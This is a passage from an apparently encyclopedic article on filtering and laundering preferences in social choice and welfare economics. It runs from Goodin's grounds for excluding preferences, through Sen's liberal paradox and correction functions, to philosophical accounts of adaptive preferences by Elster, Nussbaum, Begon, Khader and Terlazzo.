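Goodin's last ground comes from the logic of counting preferences in the first place, rather than from anything inside the person. His main example is Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. He compares it with Mill's refusal to let people sell themselves into slavery. If people's choices deserve respect because their freedom matters, that gives no reason to respect a choice to give up that freedom. Similarly, someone who counts preferences out of respect for people's dignity has no reason to count a wish to degrade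 them. This argument does apply to the spectators, even if they aren't confused, ashamed or at risk of becoming prisoners themselves.

### How far the reasons are the person's own

Goodin says that laundering on any of the first four grounds overrides people's preferences only for the sake of other preferences they actually have. A difficult case is a persecutor who is well informed, belongs to a permanent majority, approves of his own hatred and has no aims that conflict with it. None of the four grounds would exclude his hatred unless officials attributed to him a bargain he never made or a preference he doesn't have. The argument from the logic of counting would exclude it, but it rests on the purpose of the procedure, not on anything he wants.

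For less single-minded people, the claim fits some grounds better than others. An official who corrects a choice someone made on false information, or acts on someone's stated wish to be free of a craving, at least starts from a fact about that person. Hypothetical agreements and implied preferences leave much more to the official's judgment, and he may report that the driver "really" prefers safety to comfort when the ranking is the official's own.

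A related dispute is whether a laundered sum is still utilitarian. Goodin maintains that it is, because facts about why people want things are information about their utilities. Chang borrows Goodin's argument from the logic of counting to exclude external preferences, but accepts that the result is no longer utilitarian, since it gives up welfarism. The disagreement is partly about words, and Chang concedes that Sen's term "non-utility information" may mislead. But the grounds for laundering do differ. Correcting a choice based on a mistake gives a better estimate of how much utility someone would get, whereas leaving out a sadist's pleasure ignores utility that everyone agrees is there.

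### What people leave out themselves

Officials may not have to do all the laundering, because people do some of it themselves when they take part in collective decisions. Goodin thinks people can have both a private ranking of outcomes and a public-spirited one, both genuine, and that they tend to express the private one in markets and the public-spirited one in political meetings. Anthropologists who observed village meetings in Thailand found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. Community values became more important as the discussions went on.

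Goodin argues that elections push voters towards taking a moral stand because one vote almost never decides the result. A person who cares only about his own gain therefore has no good reason to vote, but someone who wants to do the right thing, or to dissociate himself from a nasty policy, gets that satisfaction whoever wins. Goodin cites research in which "symbolic values" predicted Americans' presidential votes far better than self-interest did. Other research found that voters who re-elected politicians in prosperous times were responding to the national economy, not to improvements in their own finances.

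Goodin acknowledges that the moral interpretation of these findings is his, not the researchers'. The economic finding is rather weak support for it, since a selfish voter might also look at the national economy if he thought it a better guide to his future income than last year's pay rise.

He also gives an example about the distant future. Individuals have a reason to give less weight to later benefits, because they may not live to enjoy them. By mid-century mortality figures, this risk justified a discount of about 0.4 per cent a year for a 40-year-old American and 2.15 per cent for an Indian of the same age. At those rates, a benefit of 100 units thirty years away is worth about 89 to the American today and about 53 to the Indian. Yet people vote for projects that will bring little benefit until after they are dead, and they seem to do so as members of a society that will outlive them.

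In *The Market and the Forum*, an essay from the same volume as the original version of Goodin's, Elster (1986) describes this kind of self-censorship as an alternative to simply adding up preferences. He is more interested in an idea he associates with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public debate can change what people want. He is sympathetic to this idea, but several of his doubts about it also apply to self-laundering.

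People who cannot openly argue from self-interest may only pretend to care about the common good. They may also adopt the majority's view out of conformity, which is why Elster would have more confidence in a democratic decision if a minority had voted against it. Groups can also reinforce their members' biases, and errors that everybody shares do not cancel out the way selfish errors partly may. The Thai villagers' votes may have shifted because they became more public-spirited as they talked, or because they noticed which way their neighbours were leaning.

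Elster's most awkward point for Goodin is that people can be sincere about the common good and still end up wanting whatever benefits them. There are usually many ways to make everyone better off, and each gives some group an extra benefit. Members of that group will be drawn to a social theory in which their favoured arrangement is the only way to help everybody. Elster's example is the economic theories behind the early Reagan administration. In the valley case, the 40 might sincerely argue for flood control instead of cheap electricity, and all 40 would still vote for the dam.

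If self-laundering did work perfectly, it would create a different problem. Ronald Dworkin's filter would drop the preferences of the 25 residents who want the valley kept for the walkers' sake. Complete self-laundering would leave only those preferences, unless the other residents found public-spirited reasons for theirs. The community would then hear nothing about what the walkers would lose or how badly the rest needed cheaper power. In *Bleaching preferences*, Mladenović argues that deliberation should include self-interested preferences. He points out that people vote for both self-centred and public-spirited reasons, and that talking need not lead them to agree on the common good.

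Self-laundering also works better against selfishness than against hatred. Goodin concedes that it would not filter out "principled malevolence", and his account of voting helps explain why. If people vote to take a moral stand, someone who persecutes others on principle has good reason to vote. Goodin remarks in a note that people may be more fanatical in politics than in their personal lives, because a single vote has almost no consequences.

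### Laundering by officials

Policy-makers would have to deal with what remains. Goodin accepts that this is paternalism but thinks it is mild, partly because, on the first four grounds, officials appeal to a person's actual preferences instead of to "true interests" that the person does not recognise. Later writers on paternalism similarly distinguish helping people pursue their own ends from giving them different ones. *Future Imperfect*, a paper on behavioural economics, suggests that "laundered preferences" may be another name for those that means-related paternalists privilege. But whether an official is correcting someone's means or ends is often a matter of interpretation. The driver wants both comfort and safety, and an official who ranks them for him is settling a question about ends.

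The other softening feature is that officials only disregard certain votes or demands and do not force anyone to act against his will. This is true of the spectators, since a government that refuses to stage a beating does not coerce them. It is less true of the driver, because the decision that follows laundering can be as coercive as any other. If officials ignore his vote against a seat-belt law and the law passes as a result, he has to wear the belt or pay a fine.

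Paternalism is also an odd description of the spectators' case, because officials would ignore the spectators' wishes in order to protect the prisoner, not for the spectators' own good. Goodin can try to show that the spectators have deeper preferences that favour the prisoner, and it would be useful to tell them so. But the prisoner's safety shouldn't depend on whether they have such preferences.

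Goodin relies on elections to stop officials from abusing this power. Officials need enough slack to ignore mistaken demands, but not so much that they can ignore citizens altogether. If the laundering served people's own preferences, they should eventually be grateful and can say so at the next election. That could work for smokers who later welcome a tobacco tax, but it will not work for a majority that still hates the people its officials protected. Goodin recognises that any limit on majority rule depends on the majority accepting it, and is somewhat encouraged that Americans with little regard for various constitutional rights have rarely demanded their repeal.

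Goodin's most concrete proposal is much more modest. The British House of Commons already forbids disrespectful uses of the monarch's name, and members of the US Congress may not disparage any state of the Union or personally abuse one another. Goodin would extend these courtesies to citizens and groups of citizens, so that no legislator could offer an openly racist argument for a bill. He calls the result little more than a polite fiction, since everyone may know the real motive and sponsors could boast of it outside the chamber. He still thinks the rule is worth having, because people give and withhold dignity largely through symbols.

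The proposal avoids one of Ronald Dworkin's objections, which was that legislators who ignored their constituents' external preferences would lose their seats. Under Goodin's rule, legislators can still vote as their constituents wish. But for the same reason, the rule is not an input filter in Goodin's own sense. It keeps contempt out of the official record, where a court might have looked for evidence of why the legislature passed a law, but contemptuous preferences still count fully in the vote. If most of the legislators represented people like the spectators, they could still vote for the beating, as long as they kept contempt out of the debate.

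## Filters built into formal aggregation rules

Goodin's courtesy rule does not change the vote count. Changing the count requires a filter in the formula that turns preferences into a result, which means specifying which preferences the filter alters and what replaces them. Economists have built such filters in several ways, and their formulas reveal drawbacks that are easy to miss when a filter is stated only as a principle.

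### The correction function

Let *u*ᵢ(*x*) be person *i*'s utility from option *x*, a number that is higher the more *i* wants *x*. A plain utilitarian sum for *n* people is

*W*(*x*) = *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*)

A filter adds a step before the addition. A correction function, *C*, turns each person's utilities into corrected ones, *c*ᵢ = *C*(*u*ᵢ), and society adds those up instead:

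*W*(*x*) = *c*₁(*x*) + *c*₂(*x*) + … + *c*ₙ(*x*)

In the valley case, with the 60 residents who want the valley counting as +1 each and everyone else as −1, correcting the preferences of the 30 new minds has these effects:

| Correction | Corrected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | *u* | −10 |
| Exclusion | 0 for every option | +20 |
| Discounting | *w* × *u* | 20 − 30*w* |
| Replacement | a different function, *v* | up to +50 |

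Replacement is the most powerful of these. When an official decides that the minds would want the valley if they thought more carefully, each mind's score changes from −1 to +1, and the total rises by 60. Excluding the minds raises it by only 30, so a mistaken replacement distorts the total twice as much as a mistaken exclusion.

Harsanyi's scheme replaces manifest preferences with true ones and then excludes their antisocial part, so *C* has to split a person's utility. Suppose a spectator gains 1 unit from watching the prisoner suffer but loses 0.2 from paying taxes for the guards' overtime. His utility from the beating is +0.8, so he would vote for it, but excluding the antisocial gain leaves a corrected utility of −0.2, which counts against the beating.

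*C* cannot make that split from the number 0.8 alone, just as the warehouse worker's vote could not show whether she was envious. The function therefore needs a second input, *r*ᵢ, which records why the person wants something or how they came to want it, so that *c*ᵢ = *C*(*u*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ). The formula is no more reliable than whoever supplies that record.

Setting a person's utility to zero excludes them only if the rule adds utilities together. Some egalitarians would instead choose the option whose worst-off person does best. If everyone else's utility is positive, a person whose utility is set to zero under every option is always the worst off, so all the options come out equal. To exclude someone under that rule, society would have to leave that person out of the calculation altogether.

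A more general problem is that filtering can violate the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Any filter strong enough to reverse people's rankings can do this, since a planner may correct everybody in the same direction. The conflict can sometimes be avoided. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green 2019) studies welfare criteria that combine what people want with some notion of their objective interests, and finds conditions under which such a criterion ranks options just as unanimity does. But Sen had already shown that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with even a little personal liberty.

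### Two readers and one book

Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) starts from the idea that some choices should be left to the individual. You should be free to sleep on your back or your belly, for example, even if most of your neighbours care which you choose. His best-known example involves two men, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The three options are that Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

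| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains these odd rankings. Prude hates such books, but he thinks it would be more dangerous for Lewd to read the book than for him to read it himself. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy corrupting Prude even more.

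Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so society ranks "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd would rather read it than leave it unread, so society ranks "Lewd" above "nobody". But both men prefer "Prude" to "Lewd", so by the Pareto principle society must rank "Prude" above "Lewd". The ranking is circular, so whichever option society chooses, it ranks another higher.

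The problem extends beyond this example. As *Rights and Social Choice* (2008) summarises the theorem, any method that meets two standard conditions will in some possible situations violate either the Pareto principle or the very weak requirement that everyone has at least some rights.

The two men agree only because each cares what the other reads. To match the table, suppose that Prude loses 1 unit if he reads the book and 3 if Lewd reads it, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads it and 3 if Prude does. The plain sum is +2 if Prude reads it, 0 if nobody does and −2 if Lewd does, so Prude should read a book he dislikes. Setting both men's external preferences to zero, as Ronald Dworkin would, changes the totals to −1, 0 and +1, so Lewd should read a book he likes.

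In 1975 the mathematician Julian Blau offered a narrower diagnosis, which faults external preferences only when they are meddlesome. He called people meddlesome if they oppose someone else's private choice more strongly than they care about their own. Sen's set-up contains only rankings, so Blau measured strength by position. A preference for the best option over the worst counts as stronger than a preference for the best over the middle one. Prude's objection to Lewd's reading the book spans his whole ranking, but his wish not to read it himself covers only the top two places. Lewd is meddlesome in the same way. With two people, the circle can arise only if both of them meddle, so a society that disregards meddlesome preferences can let each man decide for himself.

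This filter is less effective when there are more people. Suppose three people rank six options, from best to worst, as *abefcd*, *cdabef* and *efcdab*. The first has a right to decide between *b* and *c*, the second between *d* and *e*, and the third between *f* and *a*. All three prefer *a* to *b*, *c* to *d* and *e* to *f*. The social ranking then cycles from *a* through *f* and back to *a*, although nobody is meddlesome by Blau's definition.

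Sen suggested in 1976 that people might not want some of their own preferences to count. Prude could prefer reading the book himself to letting Lewd read it, but not want this preference to count because what Lewd reads is Lewd's affair. Sen would apply the Pareto principle only to preferences that their holders want counted. One person who respects the others' rights in this way is enough to prevent the conflict, because the principle applies only when everyone shares a preference and wants it counted.

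This filter is appealing because no official has to judge anybody's motives. It resembles Goodin's case of the man who wishes he did not feel contempt for immigrants, except that Prude need not be ashamed of anything. But it works only if someone volunteers to withhold a preference. If Prude is sure that he is protecting Lewd, and Lewd is determined to corrupt Prude, neither will do so, and Sen's proposal will not resolve their conflict.

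### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Prude and Lewd also agree for opposite reasons, since one wants to prevent corruption and the other wants to spread it. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), the philosopher Philippe Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that society has no duty to respect an agreement when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He concludes that the Pareto principle is far too broad, and thinks the objection is especially strong when people face uncertainty and disagree about both what is likely and what is good.

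Suppose two people consider a $100 bet with each other on an election, and a bookmaker charges each of them $10. Each is 80 per cent sure of winning and expects to gain $80 − $20 − $10 = $50, so both want to bet. But if one has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the other has only a 20 per cent chance. Whoever wins, one person's gain is the other's loss, and together they lose the $20 in fees.

An economist could correct this by keeping each person's tastes and replacing only the beliefs. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, studies a planner who worries that people's beliefs are distorted and must choose which belief to use. He credits Brunnermeier and colleagues with pioneering work on the problem in 2014. Their "belief-neutral" criterion avoids the choice by testing a policy against every reasonable belief, and the bet fails under all of them.

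*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious agreement can arise even among people with the same beliefs, if they hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If both bettors think that the first has between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance of winning, neither can conclude that betting is at least as good as not betting. They share that doubt, but the first is worried about the low end of the range and the second about the high end.

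Mongin's objection needs a limit, because most coalitions contain people who agree for different reasons. In the valley, 35 residents want to walk there and 25 want the walkers to have it. Nothing seems wrong with adding those groups together. This may differ from the bet because both groups' reasons can be sound at once, whereas the two bettors cannot both be right about the election.

### When everyone corrects everyone else

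All these corrections leave open who chooses the correction function. In *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (2026), the economists Uzi Segal and Zhuzhu Zhou let every member of society choose one. Members may think someone else's preferences are wrong because they harm the person who has them, harm others, are inefficient for society or are morally unacceptable, but may still be willing to compromise with members who think society should accept those preferences.

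Suppose three neighbours share a garden, and Ada and Ben want to cut down a tree that Cal loves. Keeping the tree gives everyone 0 units of utility, while cutting it down would give Ada and Ben 3 each and Cal −5. Ada thinks Ben is acting out of spite, and he thinks the same of her, so each would count the other's gain as zero. Cal believes they both just want more light. The table shows how much utility each neighbour would credit to each of the others if the tree were cut down.

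| Whose view | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Cal's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 3 | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| Ben's | 0 | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Cal's | 3 | 3 | −5 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 | −15 | −3 |

Segal and Zhou describe two ways to get from such a table to a decision. Society can first combine the figures along each row, which gives each member's overall view after corrections, and then combine those views. It can also start with the columns, which gives a socially corrected utility for each person, and then combine those utilities. With simple addition, both methods give the same total, here −3, so the tree stays. Under the uncorrected sum, 3 + 3 − 5 = +1, it would have been cut down.

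The order can matter under other rules. Suppose the neighbours add up gains and losses across people, but settle disagreements between views by taking the middle one. If they add along the rows first, the three overall views are −2, −2 and +1, so the middle one is −2 and the tree stays. If they take the middle view in each column first, Ada and Ben each gain 3, and everyone puts Cal's loss at 5. The total is +1, so the tree comes down. Whoever chooses the order could then decide the result without changing anybody's opinion.

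Segal and Zhou prove that if the two methods yield the same social ranking, society must apply a function to each corrected utility *v*ᵢⱼ (the utility that person *i* would credit to person *j*) and add up the results. The functions can change the numbers. For instance, the neighbours could count losses double, and the total would be −18 in either order. But each entry's contribution cannot depend on the other entries, which rules out taking the middle view.

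The theorem restricts how people combine corrected preferences but not how they correct them, so a neighbour could ignore everyone called Ben and still satisfy it. Letting everyone correct everyone else also weakens each person's filter. If the three neighbours average their views, Ada's wish keeps two-thirds of its weight, because Ben excludes it but the other two accept it at full strength.

This could be a sensible compromise over a tree, but it barely helps the prisoner. If the 1,000 spectators all regard their own enjoyment as legitimate and only the prisoner would exclude it, averaging the 1,001 views gives the enjoyment a weight of 1,000/1,001. The total for the beating falls from +500 to about +499. In the valley, new minds would make matters worse if their views about which preferences are legitimate were also included in the average.

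### Looking for a consistent preference under the mistakes

Ada, Ben and Cal know what they want, but a correction function has much less usable information when people's choices contradict one another. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment in which researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with cash, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

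Suppose a college takes back a student's mug and pays her $5. If the mug is worth $3.12 to her, she gains $1.88, and if it is worth $7.12, she loses $2.12. Economists who use what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls "preference purification" would treat at least one of these valuations as a mistake. They try to reconstruct what she would have preferred if no psychological quirk had distorted her reasoning, and count that preference instead. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, use a standard much like Harsanyi's true preferences.

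Infante and colleagues object that this presupposes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose consistent preferences would emerge if the shell were removed. Nobody has explained the psychology of this inner agent, and nothing guarantees that it exists. In another experiment they discuss, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. The time of choosing is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that does not show whether choosing the apple or the Mars bar is the mistake.

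The same difficulty appears in the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Let *s* be the utility of $500,000 and *b* the utility of $2.5 million, with nothing worth 0. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, the first preference means that *s* > 0.1*b* + 0.89*s*, or 0.11*s* > 0.1*b*. The second means that 0.1*b* > 0.11*s*, which contradicts the first. Changing either preference would restore consistency, but the theory gives no reason to change one instead of the other.

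Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are uncontroversial. When energy suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, a customer who chooses a higher tariff has almost certainly made a mistake. An economist can check that choice against the prices, but has no comparable standard for checking a choice between apples and Mars bars.

In *The precision fallacy* (2026), the philosopher Johanna Thoma considers a better version of purification that does not need an inner agent. On this version, purified preferences are the ones a person *ought* to have, given her underlying desires. Thoma grants that people ought to be consistent but denies that this settles which consistent preferences they ought to have. In one of her examples, someone is choosing a flat:

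| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

If she prefers whichever flat is better on more counts, she prefers D to C, E to D and C to E. She needs to give up one of these preferences, but if she has never settled how much commuting a bigger flat is worth, her desires do not determine which one. An economist who assigns her a precise ranking makes that decision for her. Thoma suspects that analysts' own values then influence the ranking. Writers on nudging, for example, tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option.

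If economists want to keep deferring to people's own views, Thoma prefers an approach by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They rank two options only when the person's choices agree across contexts, after setting aside clear mistakes such as false beliefs. In the mug case, this yields no verdict on a $5 offer but a favorable one on a $10 offer. An aggregation rule that worked this way would often return a range. If 11 of the 60 residents who want the valley would switch sides when a pollster reworded the question, the total could be anywhere from −2 to +20. A range is less useful to a planner than a single number, but a single number would require making up an opinion for the 11.

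### Preferences that depend on the policy

A decision based on people's preferences can also change those preferences. Economists call such preferences endogenous. Standard analysis treats tastes as fixed, which implies that a policy that reduces meat-eating makes people who like meat worse off, leaving aside any environmental benefits. VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous* questions that assumption, since people might come to like a different diet.

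Some evidence suggests that policies change what people want. Vora and Zappala, in *Endogenous Green Preferences*, used surveys from 38 countries to compare people of different ages in the same country and year. Those who had lived under stricter environmental policies in early adulthood were more supportive of such policies later in life. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) argue that such changes in preferences can alter the cost of cutting emissions, and therefore the best level for a carbon tax.

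This makes it harder to say what the tax is supposed to achieve. *Preferences as Policy Instrument*, an article in *Resources*, explains that environmental economists usually recommend extra protection up to the point where its cost exceeds its benefit, which they estimate from what people are willing to pay. A clean-up that costs $10 per person would fail this test if people would pay only $8 each for it. If a government campaign raised that figure to $12, the clean-up would pass, and so would many other projects if their campaigns were effective enough.

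In the formula, each person's utility now depends on both the option being judged and the option people have lived with. If the community keeps the valley, its 100 original residents may go on favouring it by 60 to 40. If it builds the dam, 25 of the 60 may come to prefer the lake, and the dam would then have a majority of 65 to 35. Either way, most residents would afterwards think the decision was right. Counting only present preferences would keep the valley, but those preferences also formed under a policy, since the residents have only ever lived without a dam.

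## Adaptive preferences

The 25 residents who come to prefer the lake may have learned something about lakes, or they may have made peace with a loss they could not prevent. They would vote the same way in either case. Elster raised the general problem in "Sour grapes", a 1982 essay in the same volume as Harsanyi's. He asked why social choice should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants if the process that shapes those wants may already have settled the choice.

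### The fox, the widows and the brick carrier

Elster took his main example from a fable by La Fontaine, in which a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. The fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get any, and Elster called preferences of this kind adaptive. A utilitarian who takes wants as given would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him. Elster argues in his later book *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) that it is difficult to justify the allocation by invoking preferences formed this way.

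Sen found a similar problem in what poor people reported about themselves. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon recounts figures Sen used about Indian widows and widowers in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. The widows suffered more malnutrition and related illness, but only 2.5 per cent of them described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of the widowers. Women were used to going without, so they were satisfied with less. A clinic that served 1,000 widows and 1,000 widowers and treated everyone who reported poor health would treat 485 men and 25 women.

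Martha Nussbaum's best-known case, from *Women and Human Development* (2000), is Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln paid women less than men and never promoted them to the better-paid work. Jayamma did not protest, because she accepted this as the way things were.

These cases are less alike than the shared label suggests. The fox acquires a false belief about the grapes. The widows may have judged their health by a lower standard than the widowers did. Jayamma may have seen no point in complaining, in which case she might have voted for equal pay as soon as anyone offered it.

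### Learning, planning and living with limits

People's wants often change along with their options, and usually nobody thinks anything has gone wrong. One innocent explanation is learning. Sen discussed farm workers who stay in the countryside even though factories in the city pay more. He suggested that if they would come to like the city after moving, their present reluctance should carry less weight in employment policy. Elster replied that this depends on why they would come to like it. Sending the workers back to the country would restore their old preference if they had only resigned themselves to the city, but not if they had learned what city life offers.

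The community could apply this test to its 25 converts by draining the lake. Elster admits that the test is imperfect, because an addiction can also be irreversible even though the addict has learned nothing from it. He suggests more broadly that the preferences of someone who has experienced both alternatives should get more weight than those of someone who has experienced only one. A society could even arrange for people to try different ways of life, but he thinks this would have a drawback, since people who spent every second year of their childhood in the countryside would make a better-informed choice but have less character.

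Deliberate character planning is different again, because the person changes their desires on purpose. A fox who knows he cannot reach the grapes might cultivate a taste for a sweeter fruit that hangs lower. Like the fox in the fable, he ends up not wanting grapes, but he does not need to believe anything false. Stoics and Buddhists have recommended something similar for desires in general.

People also adjust sensibly to fixed limits without planning to. Most adults no longer want to be the world's best opera singer or basketball player, and Nussbaum thinks it is often good that they gave up the dream. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. But it is hard to say which limits are fixed. Jayamma could do no more about the kiln's wages than a short man can do about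 his height, so her acceptance may have been just as sensible as his. A government that could regulate those wages, however, cannot cite her acceptance as a reason to leave them alone.

Elster illustrates the opposite of adaptation with an imaginary person who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. This person could move back and forth forever, and each move would be an improvement by the preferences held at the time. Such loops worry economists who want to know whether welfare comparisons make sense when tastes change. Von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) proves that adaptive preferences rule out these loops under some technical conditions. That literature treats adaptiveness as a desirable property and has little to do with deprivation.

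### Changes that people cannot see

Elster thought the fox's mistake in the fable of the sour grapes lay in how his preference arose. Because the grapes were out of reach, an unconscious process, rather than a decision, made him stop wanting them. On this account, an adaptive preference is one that such a process has shaped to fit the available options, and it is defective because the person is not in control of it. The test concerns a preference's origin, so it would apply equally to preferences about grapes, wages or votes.

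The test seems right about the fox, but as it stands it is too broad. Someone may gradually lose interest in becoming an opera singer, without ever thinking about it, and come to prefer a career in accounting. The process is unconscious and responds to a limit, but there is no reason to distrust the resulting preference.

The philosopher Ben Colburn has proposed a repair. He argues that covert influence is what undermines autonomy, meaning an explanation of the preference that its holder *must* be unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes are sour if he admitted to himself that he calls them sour because he cannot reach them. The former singer, however, can say, "I stopped wanting it because I was never going to be good enough", and remain an accountant. The repair also explains why character planning is acceptable, since people who plan to change their own tastes know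 what they are doing.

Colburn's version suggests a fairly practical procedure for adding up preferences. People are told why they want something and asked again, and if the preference disappears, the new answer counts. But Jayamma might already know why she puts up with her wages and still not ask for more, in which case the procedure wouldn't change her answer. Anyone who finds her case troubling must then be troubled by something other than hidden causes.

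Elster also noted that removing an adaptive preference can make its holder less content. A fox who admits that the grapes are sweet becomes more autonomous but also more frustrated, unless he gains a way to reach them. Elster found counteradaptive preferences less troublesome for ethics because they do not create this conflict between autonomy and welfare.

### Wanting what is bad for you

Nussbaum thinks Elster needs a theory of justice and of the goods that matter most. She would judge a changed preference mainly by its content, and would see a problem only if the preference is for something a person should not prefer, other things being equal. Her list of central goods includes nourishment, bodily health, bodily integrity and practical reason. In social choice, she would exclude a habitual preference for going without one of these goods but count an equally habitual preference for having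 it.

Nussbaum supports this with an example about educational videos from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. The videos made women more aware of their options, and most people would call that progress. But if the videos had taught women to stay at home all day, or to believe that they were made for physical abuse, nobody would call the change a correction. She infers that people who praise the videos already rely on a theory of what is worth wanting.

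This view handles Jayamma's case well. It holds that accepting lower pay because of one's sex is bad for a person, whether she came to accept it through habit, fear or careful thought. It also avoids discounting the preferences of people who want the right things for unimpressive reasons, since they don't have to show that their wish for enough food is autonomous.

Begon objects that a preference's content alone cannot show whether it is reliable. A woman who enters a religious order and a woman in a patriarchal society may both prefer to live without material comforts. The nun had other options, knew about them and was under no pressure, so her preference seems reliable while the other woman's does not. Nussbaum could answer that the nun gives up the comforts but may still value having the opportunity to enjoy them. That answer works for many ascetics, but not for one who sincerely thinks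 the opportunity is worthless.

Begon also sees a danger of circularity. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on a list of central opportunities, and regards that agreement as support for the list. If someone's view counts only when she already values what is on the list, agreement is guaranteed and so doesn't support the list.

Serene Khader's definition of adaptive preferences combines content with origin, according to a review of her 2011 book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and they might be persuaded to change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Khader avoids claiming that bad conditions *cause* such preferences, because that would portray the people who have them as mere victims. She also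 denies that the preferences must be unconscious or irrational.

Much of Khader's work warns against finding adaptive preferences where there are none. Her example is a woman who risks infection with HIV to avoid angering her husband. Suppose she has three possible lives in mind:

- protected sex and a secure home
- unprotected sex and a secure home
- protected sex and no home

A woman may want her health as well as income and physical safety, but her husband has made it impossible to have them all. An observer who sees her choose income and safety over her health might conclude that she does not care about her health. Her choice shows only that she cares more about income and safety, and she would choose to have them all if she could. Changing her preferences would accomplish nothing. Outsiders can also misread her if they mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for a failure to flourish.

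Khader's remedy is for institutions to ask people again, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing and working out with them what it requires and what prevents it. This assumes that most people want to flourish, and Khader admits that those who do not are the hard cases for her theory. If a woman has heard all the arguments, has lived in better conditions and still wants to eat less than her body needs, her preference does not meet the last part of the definition and so would not be adaptive, however harmful it is.

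Khader allows that some adaptive preferences are rational, and says that in those cases institutions should change the conditions and leave the preferences alone. The reviewer asks why anyone would call these preferences adaptive, since they seem to be ordinary preferences that lead to grim choices when conditions are bad.

### Too few options

Another way to avoid ranking people's ideals is to judge the options they had. Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, calls her account indirectly substantive. It sets requirements for the options available to a person, but none for what she finally prefers. Circumstances can leave a person insufficiently autonomous, but the account leaves open that someone could autonomously choose any given way of life.

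Terlazzo's account is an origin test that includes a moral standard, since somebody has to decide which options are adequate. It readily explains why the preference of Begon's nun passes, since she could have lived otherwise. Two women may both want to be full-time mothers when only one of them was free to take a paid job. On Terlazzo's account, the concern is the other woman's lack of alternatives, not motherhood itself. The obvious response for a planner is to provide the missing options and then ask her again what she wants.

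As a rule for discounting, however, the test would wrongly discount some important preferences. Someone who grows up enslaved and comes to want freedom forms that preference with a terrible set of options, as does a prisoner who learns to value fair trials after a guard has beaten him. Their deprivation is no reason to trust these preferences less, and if anything they know more about the subject than most people do. Terlazzo is concerned with respectful criticism of injustice, so she need not recommend such a discount, but an official who applied the test mechanically would dismiss legitimate complaints from victims of injustice.

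### Poor evidence of what people are owed

Begon avoids this result by first asking what the preference is supposed to be evidence *of*. A preference may be a poor guide to its holder's interests, in which case she calls it well-being adaptive. It may instead be a poor guide to what people are entitled to, in which case she calls it justice adaptive. The two can come apart:

| Case | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to entitlements? |
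|---|---|---|
| A captive attached to the kidnapper | Yes | Yes |
| The fox | Yes | No, since nobody owes him grapes |
| A widow who puts her children's food first | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants to be adequately nourished | No | No |

Begon is most interested in the widow. Khader had pointed out that a mother who gives her food to her children may be rational, since she may care more about them than about herself or expect them to look after her later. Begon accepts this but denies that it gives a government any reason to spend less on the widow's health than on a widower's. A planner deciding what everyone is owed can disregard the widow's contentment without calling her confused. This argument is meant to answer critics who find talk of adaptive preferences insulting to the people it describes.

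Begon identifies justice-adaptive preferences by asking whether the person had the central capabilities, meaning the real opportunities widely agreed to be essential to a good life. Nussbaum required people to value these opportunities, whereas Begon requires only that they have had them. A woman who had the chance to be economically independent and rejected it gets a say in whether economic independence belongs on the list of central capabilities. A woman who never had the chance does not get a say, although she may once she has had it.

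This kind of exclusion can apply only to people's *rejections* of an opportunity, so the enslaved person's wish for freedom is not excluded. The test therefore uses content to select which preferences to examine, and then origin to judge whether a rejection is reliable. Begon calls her view "substantive proceduralism".

Begon also limits the exclusion to evidence about which opportunities everyone should have. A widow's preference would not count as such evidence, but it would still determine how much she eats. A single weight between 0 and 1 cannot express this, because the right weight depends on which question is being decided.

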